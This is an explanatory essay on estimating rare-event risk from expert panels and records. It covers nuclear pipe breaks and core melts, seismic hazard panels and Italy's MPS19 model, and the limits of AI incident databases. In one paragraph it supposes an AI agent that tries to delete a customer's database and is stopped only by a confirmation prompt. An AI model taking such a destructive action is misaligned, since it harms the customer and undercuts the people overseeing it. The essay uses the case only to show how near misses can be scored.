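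The NRC then chose the sizes of real pipes instead of a number from either method. It reasoned that a pipe is more likely to snap completely than a larger pipe is to develop a hole of the same size. For PWRs it chose the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, which usually has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. For BWRs it chose pipes generally 18 to 24 inches across. Both choices are near the cautious end of the spread.

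Plant owners objected that this was too cautious. The Westinghouse Owners Group wrote that a rate of once in 100,000 years corresponded to a PWR break of only three or four inches, roughly the size the panel's geometric means imply. But the NRC's own advisory committee had recommended against issuing an earlier draft in 2006, mainly because it wanted more protection against large breaks.

Converting the disagreement into inches was useful. Analysts of AI risk could do something similar by checking whether two ways of pooling expert judgments would lead a company to buy different safeguards, in which case the disagreement is worth resolving.

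In a later analysis, the NRC updated the rates of pipe damage with US records up to mid-2024, but still used the 2008 panel's estimates to derive the probability that damage becomes a break.

### A core-melt estimate and its critics

A pipe break is only one way for an accident to start. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a reactor's core overheating and melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its analysts estimated the rates of equipment failures and human errors, then combined them along the sequences of events that could melt the core.

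The commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the group presented its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to an NRC summary, the group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study had greatly understated their error bounds. Lewis made the same distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said there was no way of measuring whether the findings were right. The group also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticism.

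The commission then announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Researchers closer to the industry defended the estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, accepted that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. But it concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the true rate about 1 in 240,000.

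In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%.

How far the accident should have moved the estimate depends on the strength of the prior, and so on the error bounds that Lewis had criticised. If an analyst treats 1 in 20,000 as the mean of a gamma prior equivalent to 100,000 reactor-years of data, one accident in 400 reactor-years raises the estimate only to about 1 in 17,000. If the prior is equivalent to 10,000 reactor-years, the same accident raises it to about 1 in 7,000.

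### Near misses as evidence

One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but plants had also reported many precursors, events that went part of the way to an accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, used plant operators' reports from 1969 to 1979 to estimate how close these precursors came to severe core damage.

The central number is the conditional probability of core damage, given what has already failed. Take a plant that loses the water supply to its steam generators while a relief valve sticks open, as happened at Three Mile Island. Suppose, in invented numbers, that operators fail to notice the open valve 10% of the time, and that emergency cooling then fails in 5% of those cases. The conditional probability is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, so the event counts as 0.005 of an accident even if the core survives. The analyst adds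 up these fractions and divides by exposure:

core-damage rate ≈ sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

This sum depends much less on luck than a count of accidents does. If a fleet has 100 precursors, each with a 2% chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of accidents is two. There is also a 13% chance of no accidents, in which case the owners might conclude that their plants were safe. The precursor sum is 2 however many accidents occur.

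Minarick and Kukielka judged 52 events significant and ranked precursors by their probability of severe core damage. According to an NRC summary, they estimated an overall rate of 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California and a cable fire contributed most to the estimate. The estimate was 34 to 90 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study and at least 400 times the figure implied by the defence of that study from Science Applications, where Minarick and Kukielka worked.

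An accident that did happen is hard to score because the result depends on which failures the analyst conditions on. Three Mile Island scores 1 if she conditions on everything that went wrong, but 0.005 in the invented example if she conditions only on the lost water supply and the stuck valve. Over 400 reactor-years, a score of 1 contributes 2.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which by itself falls within the published range.

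Scoring accidents as 1 and near misses at their conditional probabilities also counts the same risk twice. In the fleet with 100 precursors, the two expected accidents would add 2 and the other 98 events would add 1.96, for a total of almost 4. The correct total is 2, which the analyst gets by counting only the accidents or by scoring each of the 100 events at 2%.

The NRC recounts that the study was controversial because its estimate was so high. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up, issued its own review in September 1982, listed in the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. A plant owner had fair grounds to object, because a few dramatic events drove the result, plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island, and an industry average is a poor guide to a plant with different equipment. Minutes of an NRC meeting record plans to use more data from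 individual plants, and the next report, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, revised the method for 1980 and 1981 in response to comments.

Later experience also suggests that the estimate was too high for the years that followed. From 1980 to 2006, US plants ran for roughly 2,600 reactor-years without another case of severe core damage. If the true rate had been even at the low end of the 1982 range, the chance of that would have been about 1%. Plants may have become safer, or the estimate may have been too high from the start. The accident count alone is weak evidence that plants became safer, because at a constant rate, a single accident in 3,000 reactor-years would have had a 13% chance of falling in the first 400.

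A simple count of precursors would not settle the question either. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* covers 109 events from 1982 and 1983, each with a conditional probability of severe core damage of at least one in a million. If all 109 were at that minimum, they would add up to about 0.0001 of an accident, while a single event at 1% would count for almost a hundred times as much.

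AI companies could score near misses in the same way. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a customer's database and only a confirmation prompt prevents it. If people approve such prompts without reading them 5% of the time, twenty of these near misses count as one expected loss. The company can measure the 5% by testing its own staff, whereas reactor analysts can't measure the equivalent rate for most of the last steps before a meltdown.

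### Which meltdowns count

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and several groups of researchers argued for estimating the accident rate from the worldwide record instead of engineering models, though they counted different events. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque studied core meltdowns with a model that gives recent years more weight, so an accident after a long quiet period raises the estimate sharply. Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé counted accidents by their level on the international severity scale. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette counted events above a threshold of financial damage and found that their rate had fallen since the 1970s, although the costliest accidents still accounted for most of the total damage.

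Such choices can determine whether the record contradicts the experts' estimates. The table applies several of them to the same history, up to 2011. The last column gives the chance of at least as many events as were counted if the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000 were right for every reactor included.

| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
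| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.0001% |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl and reactors of its design | 2 | 14,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 16% |
| Accidents since 1990 | 1 | 9,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 36% |

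Analysts would reject the 1975 estimate if they counted melted reactors, but would see no reason to if they counted accidents since 1990. Statisticians call the group of cases used to calculate a rate the reference class, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

Counting Fukushima as three independent events is wrong for this test because one tsunami caused all three, though counting three makes sense when estimating how many reactors will be lost. It is reasonable to leave out Chernobyl when the question is about American plants, since its design was very different. Excluding Fukushima is harder to justify because its boiling-water reactors were of American design, and one of the two plants the Reactor Safety Study analysed was of the same general type.

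The choice of dates also biases the estimate. Starting the count in 1990 lowers the rate by leaving out Chernobyl. Stopping in 2011 raises it, because the Fukushima accident that year prompted the calculation, and a count that ends just after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

The risk analyst Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, gave the strongest reply to the worldwide counts. Estimates based on those counts treat past, present and future reactors as exchangeable, so that an accident in any one is equally informative about the rest. He thinks they have little value in regulatory decisions for that reason. He adds that probabilistic risk assessments evaluate possible accidents to inform decision makers and do not "predict" the future.

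He is right that a reactor built in the 1960s is a poor guide to one designed after Fukushima. But the argument also weakens the experts' position. If we can learn almost nothing about new reactors from old ones, we have hardly any record for the new ones, and nobody can check whether the experts' estimates for them are better than those of 1975. A regulator who no longer claims to predict accident rates also can't use the estimates to say that one risk is ten times another.

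An analyst can give old reactors partial weight by multiplying their accidents and their reactor-years by the same fraction. This leaves the observed rate unchanged but gives it less weight against the prior. With a prior of 1 in 20,000 worth 10,000 reactor-years, the three accidents raise the estimate to 1 in 7,000 at full weight and to about 1 in 11,000 at a quarter weight. At zero weight, the estimate stays at 1 in 20,000. The choice of fraction is a judgment, and experts can argue about it by comparing designs, safety systems and sites before they see how it changes the estimate.

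## Earthquake hazard: structured panels, equal weights and tests against recorded shaking

US regulators faced an even wider disagreement over earthquakes than over pipe breaks. Seismic hazard is the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength in a given period. Engineers often measure strength by peak ground acceleration, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity (g). Analysts estimate the hazard by combining a model of how often earthquakes of each size occur in the region with a ground-motion model, which predicts how hard an earthquake of a given size and distance will shake the site. In the eastern United States, strong earthquakes are so rare that both models depend heavily on expert judgment.

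### Two studies of the same reactors

The US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that an earthquake like the one at Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Two groups then estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains and published their results in 1989. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites and questioned individual experts about earthquake sources and ground motion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. It grouped its experts on earthquake sources into teams and had its own analysts weight the ground-motion models.

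A National Research Council panel later found that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. A regulator could have used either study to decide which plant to inspect first, but could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which study they used to compare earthquakes with floods or equipment failures.

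Much of Livermore's high mean came from one person, ground-motion expert 5. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, Livermore recognised that this expert's model could dominate the upper end of the results, particularly at rock sites. Critics questioned how the expert had adapted data from the western United States to the East. The same document raises the opposite concern about EPRI, that it may have understated the uncertainty in its ground-motion models.

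A modest disagreement about shaking becomes a large one about hazard because strong shaking is much rarer than weak shaking. Suppose that an acceleration twice as high is eight times as rare. An expert who expects every earthquake to shake the site four times as hard as her colleagues do will estimate a hazard 64 times theirs. If four experts estimate that damaging shaking occurs once in 100,000 years, she will estimate once in about 1,600 years. The median rate of the five stays at once in 100,000 years, but the mean rate is once in about 7,400 years, and her estimate accounts for 94% of that mean.

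In 1987, Livermore at first attributed the gap to the studies' different ground-motion models and minimum earthquake sizes, and to the fact that only Livermore had corrected for local soil. That didn't explain why competent scientists had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the gap to how the two groups had questioned their experts. The National Research Council panel reports that allowing for this reduced the differences to small factors. The closer agreement removed a practical problem for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it didn't show that either set of figures was right.

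### The SSHAC procedure

In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. Its seven members included Apostolakis, who later argued against estimating reactor risk from worldwide accident counts. Their report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributes differences between hazard studies mainly to procedure rather than earth science. The National Research Council panel complained that the committee claimed to have reviewed many past studies but cited only Livermore's and EPRI's.

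The procedure separates roles that earlier panels had mixed up. A proponent argues for one model. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, for example from mapping the faults near a site. An evaluator judges how credible each competing model is. An integrator combines the evaluations into one probability distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person can play several roles at different times, but everyone should know which role that person is playing.

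The committee defined four levels of study, and advised keeping the most expensive for questions that are contentious, complex and important to the result:

| Level | Who evaluates the models | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The integrator | Reads the literature |
| 2 | The integrator | Also questions proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts | Debates in workshops, then gives judgments that the integrator combines |

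Studies at every level aim to represent the views of the "informed technical community", meaning the views the whole field would hold if everyone in it had seen the same data and joined the same discussions. Each expert on a Level 4 panel therefore gives her own distribution first, then estimates the whole community's. This lets her defend a low estimate while acknowledging that most of her colleagues would go higher.

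The experts need to agree only on how to represent the scientific disagreement fairly. In the committee's trial workshops, experts differed over which ground-motion model they would choose if they could use only one, but their weights were remarkably similar when they could spread them over all the models. Some of the earlier conflict probably came from asking people to choose a single model. However, long discussion can also make people think alike, and the workshops didn't test whether the shared weights were accurate.

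The NRC has since revised the procedure, with help from *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), which draws on experience from real studies. The NRC's 2012 guidance changed the stated aim from the community's views to "technically defensible interpretations". That is an improvement, because a view's popularity doesn't establish whether it is defensible.

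### Equal weights, argued weights and Cooke's objection

Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights for a Level 4 panel because equal weighting avoids the awkward questions of who the best expert is and how to set unequal weights. A regulator who scored named scientists would have to defend the scores in public. But equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, have seen the same models and data, and together form a fair sample of their field.

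An outlier can break the last condition. One expert in an earlier study gave a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%. If only one specialist in a hundred held it, the committee would give it about 1%. Cutting the fifth expert's weight from 20% to 1% in the ground-motion example lowers the mean hazard from once in 7,400 years to once in about 61,000.

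That eightfold change depends on a guess about how many scientists share a view. It also treats the share of scientists who hold a view as the chance that the view is right, which fails when a whole field makes the same mistake. The committee also tells integrators not to bother reducing the weight of an expert whose hazard estimate is unusually low, because doing so hardly affects the mean. This is true in each case, but if integrators challenge only the unusually high estimates, they can only lower the mean.

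An integrator can also argue for a combined distribution without numerical weights. Suppose two experts disagree because one relies on evidence that the other dismisses. If the integrator finds that evidence irrelevant at low values but possibly relevant at moderate ones, she can draw the distribution to reflect this and publish her reasons. Others can dispute those reasons more easily than an unexplained weight of 0.2.

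Cooke objects that none of this tests the experts. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, he argued that analysts should check experts' numbers empirically, as they would any other scientific data. A panel could describe its field's opinion perfectly even if the whole field were overconfident. Defenders of the SSHAC procedure reply that calibration questions have known answers, while the panel's real task is to weigh competing theories about faults that may not move for thousands of years, so skill at answering calibration questions may be a poor guide to skill at weighing those theories.

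The reply is strong for questions such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce, but weaker for ground motion, because moderate earthquakes are common enough to test predictions against. An analyst could have asked Livermore's five ground-motion experts to predict the readings at particular instruments in the next few earthquakes. Their accuracy would have been a better basis for reducing expert 5's weight than a count of the expert's supporters, provided the new weights also did better on questions not used to set them.

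### Ten experts on a volcano at Yucca Mountain

The Department of Energy used a panel of this kind at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury nuclear waste. Ten experts estimated the chance that a new volcano would break through the repository. The youngest volcano nearby is about 80,000 years old, and only a handful formed there in the past million years. Each expert weighed competing models of where and how often volcanoes appear, and the analysts gave all ten experts equal weight. The combined 1996 estimate had a mean of 1.5 in 100 million per year and a 90% range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

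Under US rules, the department could ignore events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, which is 1 in 100 million per year. The panel's mean was just above that limit, so the department had to study what an eruption would do to the waste. The margin was small, but dropping one expert would have brought the mean below the limit only if that expert's own mean was above 6 in 100 million per year, four times the panel's.

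No record could settle the question, because the chance of a million years passing without an eruption through the site is 98.5% at the panel's mean rate and still 95% at the top of the range.

Budnitz and colleagues reproduce the rules that a separate study of earthquakes at Yucca Mountain set in advance for removing experts. The study could remove anyone who promoted a single model to the exclusion of all others, repeatedly arrived unprepared or was hostile to colleagues. The rule against promoting a single model stops advocates from dominating a panel. It could also exclude someone who is certain for good reason, so a study should publish the views of anyone it removes.

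### What a branch weight means

Analysts usually put a panel's competing models into a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a question, each branch is a possible answer, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. Here is a tree with one fork and invented numbers, for shaking above 0.15 g at one site:

| Branch | Weight | Exceedances per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large earthquakes happen only on known faults | 0.7 | 0.001 |
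| Large earthquakes can also happen elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.004 |

The mean hazard is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0019 per year, or about once in 530 years.

The weight of 0.7 is a degree of belief that the first model is right, or at least the better guide. It doesn't mean that the first model holds in 70% of years. If one of the two models is right, the long-run rate is either 0.001 or 0.004, not the weighted average of 0.0019. Seismologists use "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt about which model is right and "aleatory variability" for the chance variation that would remain even with the right model.

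Records can change the weights through Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the record under that branch

The chance of 50 years without such shaking is 95% under the first branch and 82% under the second, so a record like that raises the first branch's weight only from 0.70 to 0.73. One exceedance in those 50 years would cut the weight to 0.40, so a single event can be much more informative than decades without one.

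### Italy's model: test scores multiplied by expert weights

Italy's national hazard model, MPS19, weights its branches using both tests and expert judgment. *The new Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)* (Meletti, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 models of earthquake rates, built by separate groups that worked independently so that nobody would adjust a model towards the consensus.

The team first checked whether each model gave about the right number of past earthquakes and put them in the right places. All 11 passed for the country as a whole, but seven failed in at least one of seven regions. Where a model failed, the team replaced its rates with a weighted average of the other models' rates. It then gave each model two scores, one that rewards often being close to what happened and one that rewards never failing badly.

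Six experts then compared the models in pairs, judging which was more scientifically credible. According to the *Supplementary Material to The New Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)*, they saw neither the test scores nor how each model would affect the final hazard estimate. This kept the scores from anchoring their judgments and made it harder to favour models that confirmed what they already believed about Italy's hazard.

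The final weight of each model is

W = W₁ × W₂ ÷ C

where W₁ comes from the tests, W₂ comes from the experts, and C makes the weights add up to 1.

| Model | Built from | Test weight | Expert weight | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MA1 | Earthquake zones | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.13 |
| MA2 | Earthquake zones | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| MA3 | Earthquake zones | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| MA4 | Earthquake zones | 0.114 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
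| MA5 | Earthquake zones | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| MF1 | Faults | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.13 |
| MF2 | Faults | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.08 |
| MS1 | Smoothed past earthquakes | 0.114 | 0.219 | 0.24 |
| MS2 | Smoothed past earthquakes | 0.144 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| MG1 | Satellite data on ground movement | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.01 |
| MG2 | Satellite data on ground movement | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.01 |

Because the two sets of weights are multiplied, a zero from either the experts or the tests removes a model. Multiplication also gives more influence to the source whose weights vary more. The experts' weights differ by a factor of 11 and the test weights by a factor of less than five, so the experts had more influence, although nobody set their share as a percentage, which OWASP did. The two models with the largest final weights, MA4 and MS1, were the ones the experts rated highest, while two other models had done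 better in the tests.

The team weighted ground-motion models by the same rule, with test weights based on ranks. The best three had 93, 82 and 75 points, which became weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Ranks don't show how much better one model is than another, so if 300 more years of records confirmed the same order, the weights would stay the same. Bayes' rule would instead move nearly all the weight to the best model. MPS19's rule is therefore closer to a fixed-weight blend than to a Bayesian update.

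There was good reason to be cautious about the tests, because many of the models were built from the same earthquake catalogue that the team used to test them. A model could therefore score well by fitting past earthquakes too closely. Meletti and colleagues acknowledge that models built from other data probably scored too low. The two satellite models, which make little use of the catalogue, were among the three with the lowest test weights. The tests tend to penalise independent evidence, which is valuable in a logic tree because its errors are less likely to match those of the other models.

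### Updating 24 branches with French records

In 2017 Secanell, Martin and colleagues used records to set the weights directly. Their logic tree for south-eastern France combined three models of earthquake sources, four ground-motion models and two earthquake catalogues, giving 24 branches. Each branch started with a weight of 1/24, or 0.042.

French instruments had recorded little strong shaking, so the researchers extended the record with historical reports of damage. They used these reports to estimate the accelerations that 11 stations would have recorded between 1850 and 1962. The estimates exceeded 50 cm/s² (about 0.05 g) 13 times.

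| Branch | Exceedances predicted | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.001 |

The update moved weight to the branches that predicted the most shaking, which raised the estimated hazard. But no branch predicted close to 13 exceedances. If the stations were independent, the chance of so many would be only about 0.5% even under branch 1. The researchers suggest that the simplified tree, the short period or the models themselves could explain the mismatch.

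Updating a logic tree only moves weight among the branches already in it, so the estimated rate can never exceed the rate on the highest branch. The gamma priors used for reactor valves have no such limit. One remedy is to add a branch with much higher rates than anyone expects and give it a small weight, perhaps 5%. A panel ranking AI risks could do the same for failure modes whose rates the experts might all have underestimated.

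The large change in weights also depends on treating the stations as independent. The published weights make branch 1 about 150 times as credible as branch 24, close to the factor of 200 that a Poisson calculation gives. The researchers' formula can allow for earthquakes that shake several stations at once. If each earthquake shook an average of two stations past the threshold, the factor would be only about 8.

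A second test used instrument readings from 11 stations and a much lower threshold of 5 cm/s². The stations had recorded shaking above it once, less often than the tree predicted, so this update lowered the hazard estimate, whereas the historical record had raised it. The historical record covers more years and the stronger shaking that engineers care about, but experts also had to choose the formulas used to derive its accelerations.

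*Updating of a Psha Based on Bayesian Inference With Historical Macroseismic Intensities* describes converting predicted accelerations into damage intensities before comparing them with the historical reports. Selva and Sandri (2013), in *Probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, also used historical intensities to update a logic-tree model for Emilia-Romagna in northern Italy. Comparing intensities leaves the historical reports as people recorded them, but the conversion can still be wrong.

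### How much a quiet record can show

Building codes often use the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or once in 475 years on average. If a hazard map is right about that level, a site has a 90% chance of going 50 years without stronger shaking. If the true rate is twice what the map gives, the chance is still 81%.

Pooling sites helps. The table assumes that the sites are independent and that an analyst rejects the map when it gives a count that high less than a 5% chance.

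| Record | Exceedances expected if the map is right | Count needed to reject it | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 site for 50 years | 0.1 | 2 | 2% |
| 50 sites for 30 years | 3.2 | 7 | 44% |
| 200 sites for 30 years | 12.6 | 20 | 88% |

The last column is the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting an error of that size. Even with 50 sites, the test would detect a twofold error less than half the time.

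Real sites aren't independent, because one large earthquake can shake many of them. If every such earthquake shook two of the 200 sites past the limit, the test's power would fall from 88% to 61%. Incidents at companies that run the same AI model are correlated in the same way, since one flaw can cause incidents at all of them. A hundred such companies with clean records are much weaker evidence of safety than a hundred independent ones.

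Mak and Schorlemmer, in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps...*, pooled all the observations within each large region because a meaningful comparison needs a lot of data. In Italy, Meletti and colleagues used stations at least 30 km apart that had run for at least 30 years. They also tested weaker shaking, with a 30% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, to get more events. The extra events make the test more powerful, but a model that is right about moderate shaking can still be wrong about the strongest shaking.

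MPS19 passed both tests and was consistent overall with centuries of damage reports from 27 places. Meletti and colleagues treat the stations as independent and call this conservative, because allowing for correlation would make the model even harder to reject. The pass would therefore probably survive a more careful calculation, but the difficulty of rejecting a model also means that a bad one could easily have passed. The project's outside reviewers called the comparison a "sanity check" and said it was not strictly a validation, because the test data were not independent of the data used to build the model.

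### The dispute over failed maps

In 2012 the geophysicists Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that hazard maps often fail. They pointed to the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008, in Haiti in 2010 and off Tohoku, Japan, in 2011, which caused disasters where maps had shown fairly low hazard. They wanted mapmakers to state uncertainties more clearly and test their maps objectively.

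Defenders of the maps, including Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey, replied that a few destructive earthquakes can't refute a probabilistic map. If a map is right about 1,000 independent sites, shaking at about 100 of them will exceed the 10%-in-50-years level within 50 years. A critic who looks only at those 100 will always find apparent failures. Meletti and colleagues make a similar point about Italy, where people often mistake the mapped value for the strongest possible shaking. Shaking near a large earthquake will usually exceed that value, even if the map is right.

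The defence is correct about single earthquakes, but the same defence could be made for a bad map, so the demand for objective tests was reasonable. A single earthquake can, however, refute a model that gave it no chance of happening. Japan's national model had not allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, and one happened. Defenders fairly blamed the inputs rather than the method. But the inputs came from expert judgment, and a panel that faithfully represented its field would have made the same mistake.

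## AI incident records as evidence: missing reports, unknown exposure and changing systems

AI incident records contain only the incidents that somebody noticed and made public. They hardly ever include a figure for how much people used the system, and developers have often replaced the model by the time an entry appears. By contrast, a seismologist who tests a hazard map knows how long each instrument ran and can be fairly sure that it registered every strong shock. Reactor operators likewise log a valve's failures together with its hours of service.

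### What the main records contain

AI incidents had no agreed definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), so each collection uses its own.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Who supplies it | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Volunteers, checked by editors | Entries numbered up to 1,618 (July 2026) |
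| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Its own editors | At least 2,034 incidents from May 2023 to June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News of an AI harm, or of an event that could lead to one | Software that sorts news articles | About 17,600 (September 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An entry in the AI Incident Database | Language models that label the entry | Same incidents as that database |
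| EU AI Act reports | A serious incident | Companies | Not public |
| California SB 53 reports | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | A few leading AI developers | Not public |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that, by spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions, and that most of these contributors passed on articles they had come across. The AIAAIC figure comes from *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which collected AIAAIC incidents to help designers of new products find relevant past failures.

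The OECD monitor is much larger, partly because it also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. It contains many duplicates and general articles. Researchers who searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three collections and dropped hazards and duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

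The MIT tracker adds labels for cause, type and severity, but no new incidents. Severity is hard to label correctly, even for people. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents. Their weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiplying incident counts by these labels to get expected harm therefore combines two doubtful numbers.

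Incident-reporting laws should produce better data. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and since August 2025 providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report theirs to the EU AI Office. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. But none of these laws requires regulators to publish individual reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, describes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the terms and begin with voluntary reporting.

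### Why counts can't reveal the reporting probability

Call the reporting probability r. If the true rate is λ, an exposure of T produces about rλT reported incidents, so the record is worth only rT of exposure. An analyst who knows r can put this into the updating formula:

(α + n) ÷ (β + rT)

The invented panel's prior was Gamma(10, 100), with a mean of 0.1 incidents per system-year. A record of 100 incidents in 5,000 system-years cut its estimate to 0.022. If only one incident in five had reached the record, the record would be equivalent to 100 incidents in 1,000 system-years with full reporting, and the estimate would be 110/1,100, or 0.1, the same as the experts' prior mean.

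A count of 100 reports over 5,000 system-years is equally consistent with several incident rates. The true rate could be 0.1 per system-year with one in five incidents reported, 0.2 with one in ten reported, or 0.02 with full reporting. A longer record doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the expected number of reports is the same in all three for any exposure. If the fraction of incidents reported, r, could be anything from 5% to 50%, the rate stays uncertain by a factor of ten whether the record covers 5,000 system-years or 5 million.

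Underreporting can distort a ranking because r clearly differs between failure modes. If r were the same for all of them, every count would shrink by the same proportion and the order would not change. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six filters between an incident and a database: people have to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 90% of incidents pass each filter, 53% reach the database, but if only 50% pass each one, fewer than 2% do. A chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral in English passes most of the filters easily, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in the database.

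Editors' choices about where to search also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that came partly from a deliberate search of local news. Political influence was the second-largest of the ten groups that quarter, but 14 of its 25 entries concerned Kosovo, and without them it would have tied for sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Atherton's searches of Balkan and other south-eastern European sources also contributed heavily to the previous quarter's 109 entries.

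Companies publish the least about their own failures, although they know the most about them. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with US financial filings, the companies involved had reported 33 (1.7%) in those filings. This isn't an estimate of r, because all 1,901 incidents were already public and r would have to include incidents that never became public. McGregor blames the lack of disclosure on legal liability, since a frank account of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that much of the repair work, including retraining and changes to monitoring, also stays private.

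### Estimating r from overlapping lists

Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose database A lists 120 incidents of some kind, database B lists 80, and 24 appear in both. B therefore contains 20% of A's incidents. If B was no more likely to find those incidents than any others, it contains about 20% of all incidents, and the total is

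(120 × 80) ÷ 24 = 400

Together the databases list 176 different incidents, so their combined reporting probability is 44%.

Capture-recapture assumes that appearing in one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing in the other. AI incident databases break that assumption because they rely on the same news. Suppose 400 incidents happen, only 100 reach the press, and each of two databases independently picks up 60 of those. About 36 will be in both, so the formula gives a total of 100 (60 × 60 / 36) and misses the other 300. For databases built from news, the result is best read as an estimate of how many incidents the press covered.

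Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped records that shared a link to an article, or that had similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to judge the doubtful cases. They instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule suits a database, but it can inflate a capture-recapture estimate. If the matching in the example had missed six of the 24 shared incidents, the estimated total would have been 533 instead of 400.

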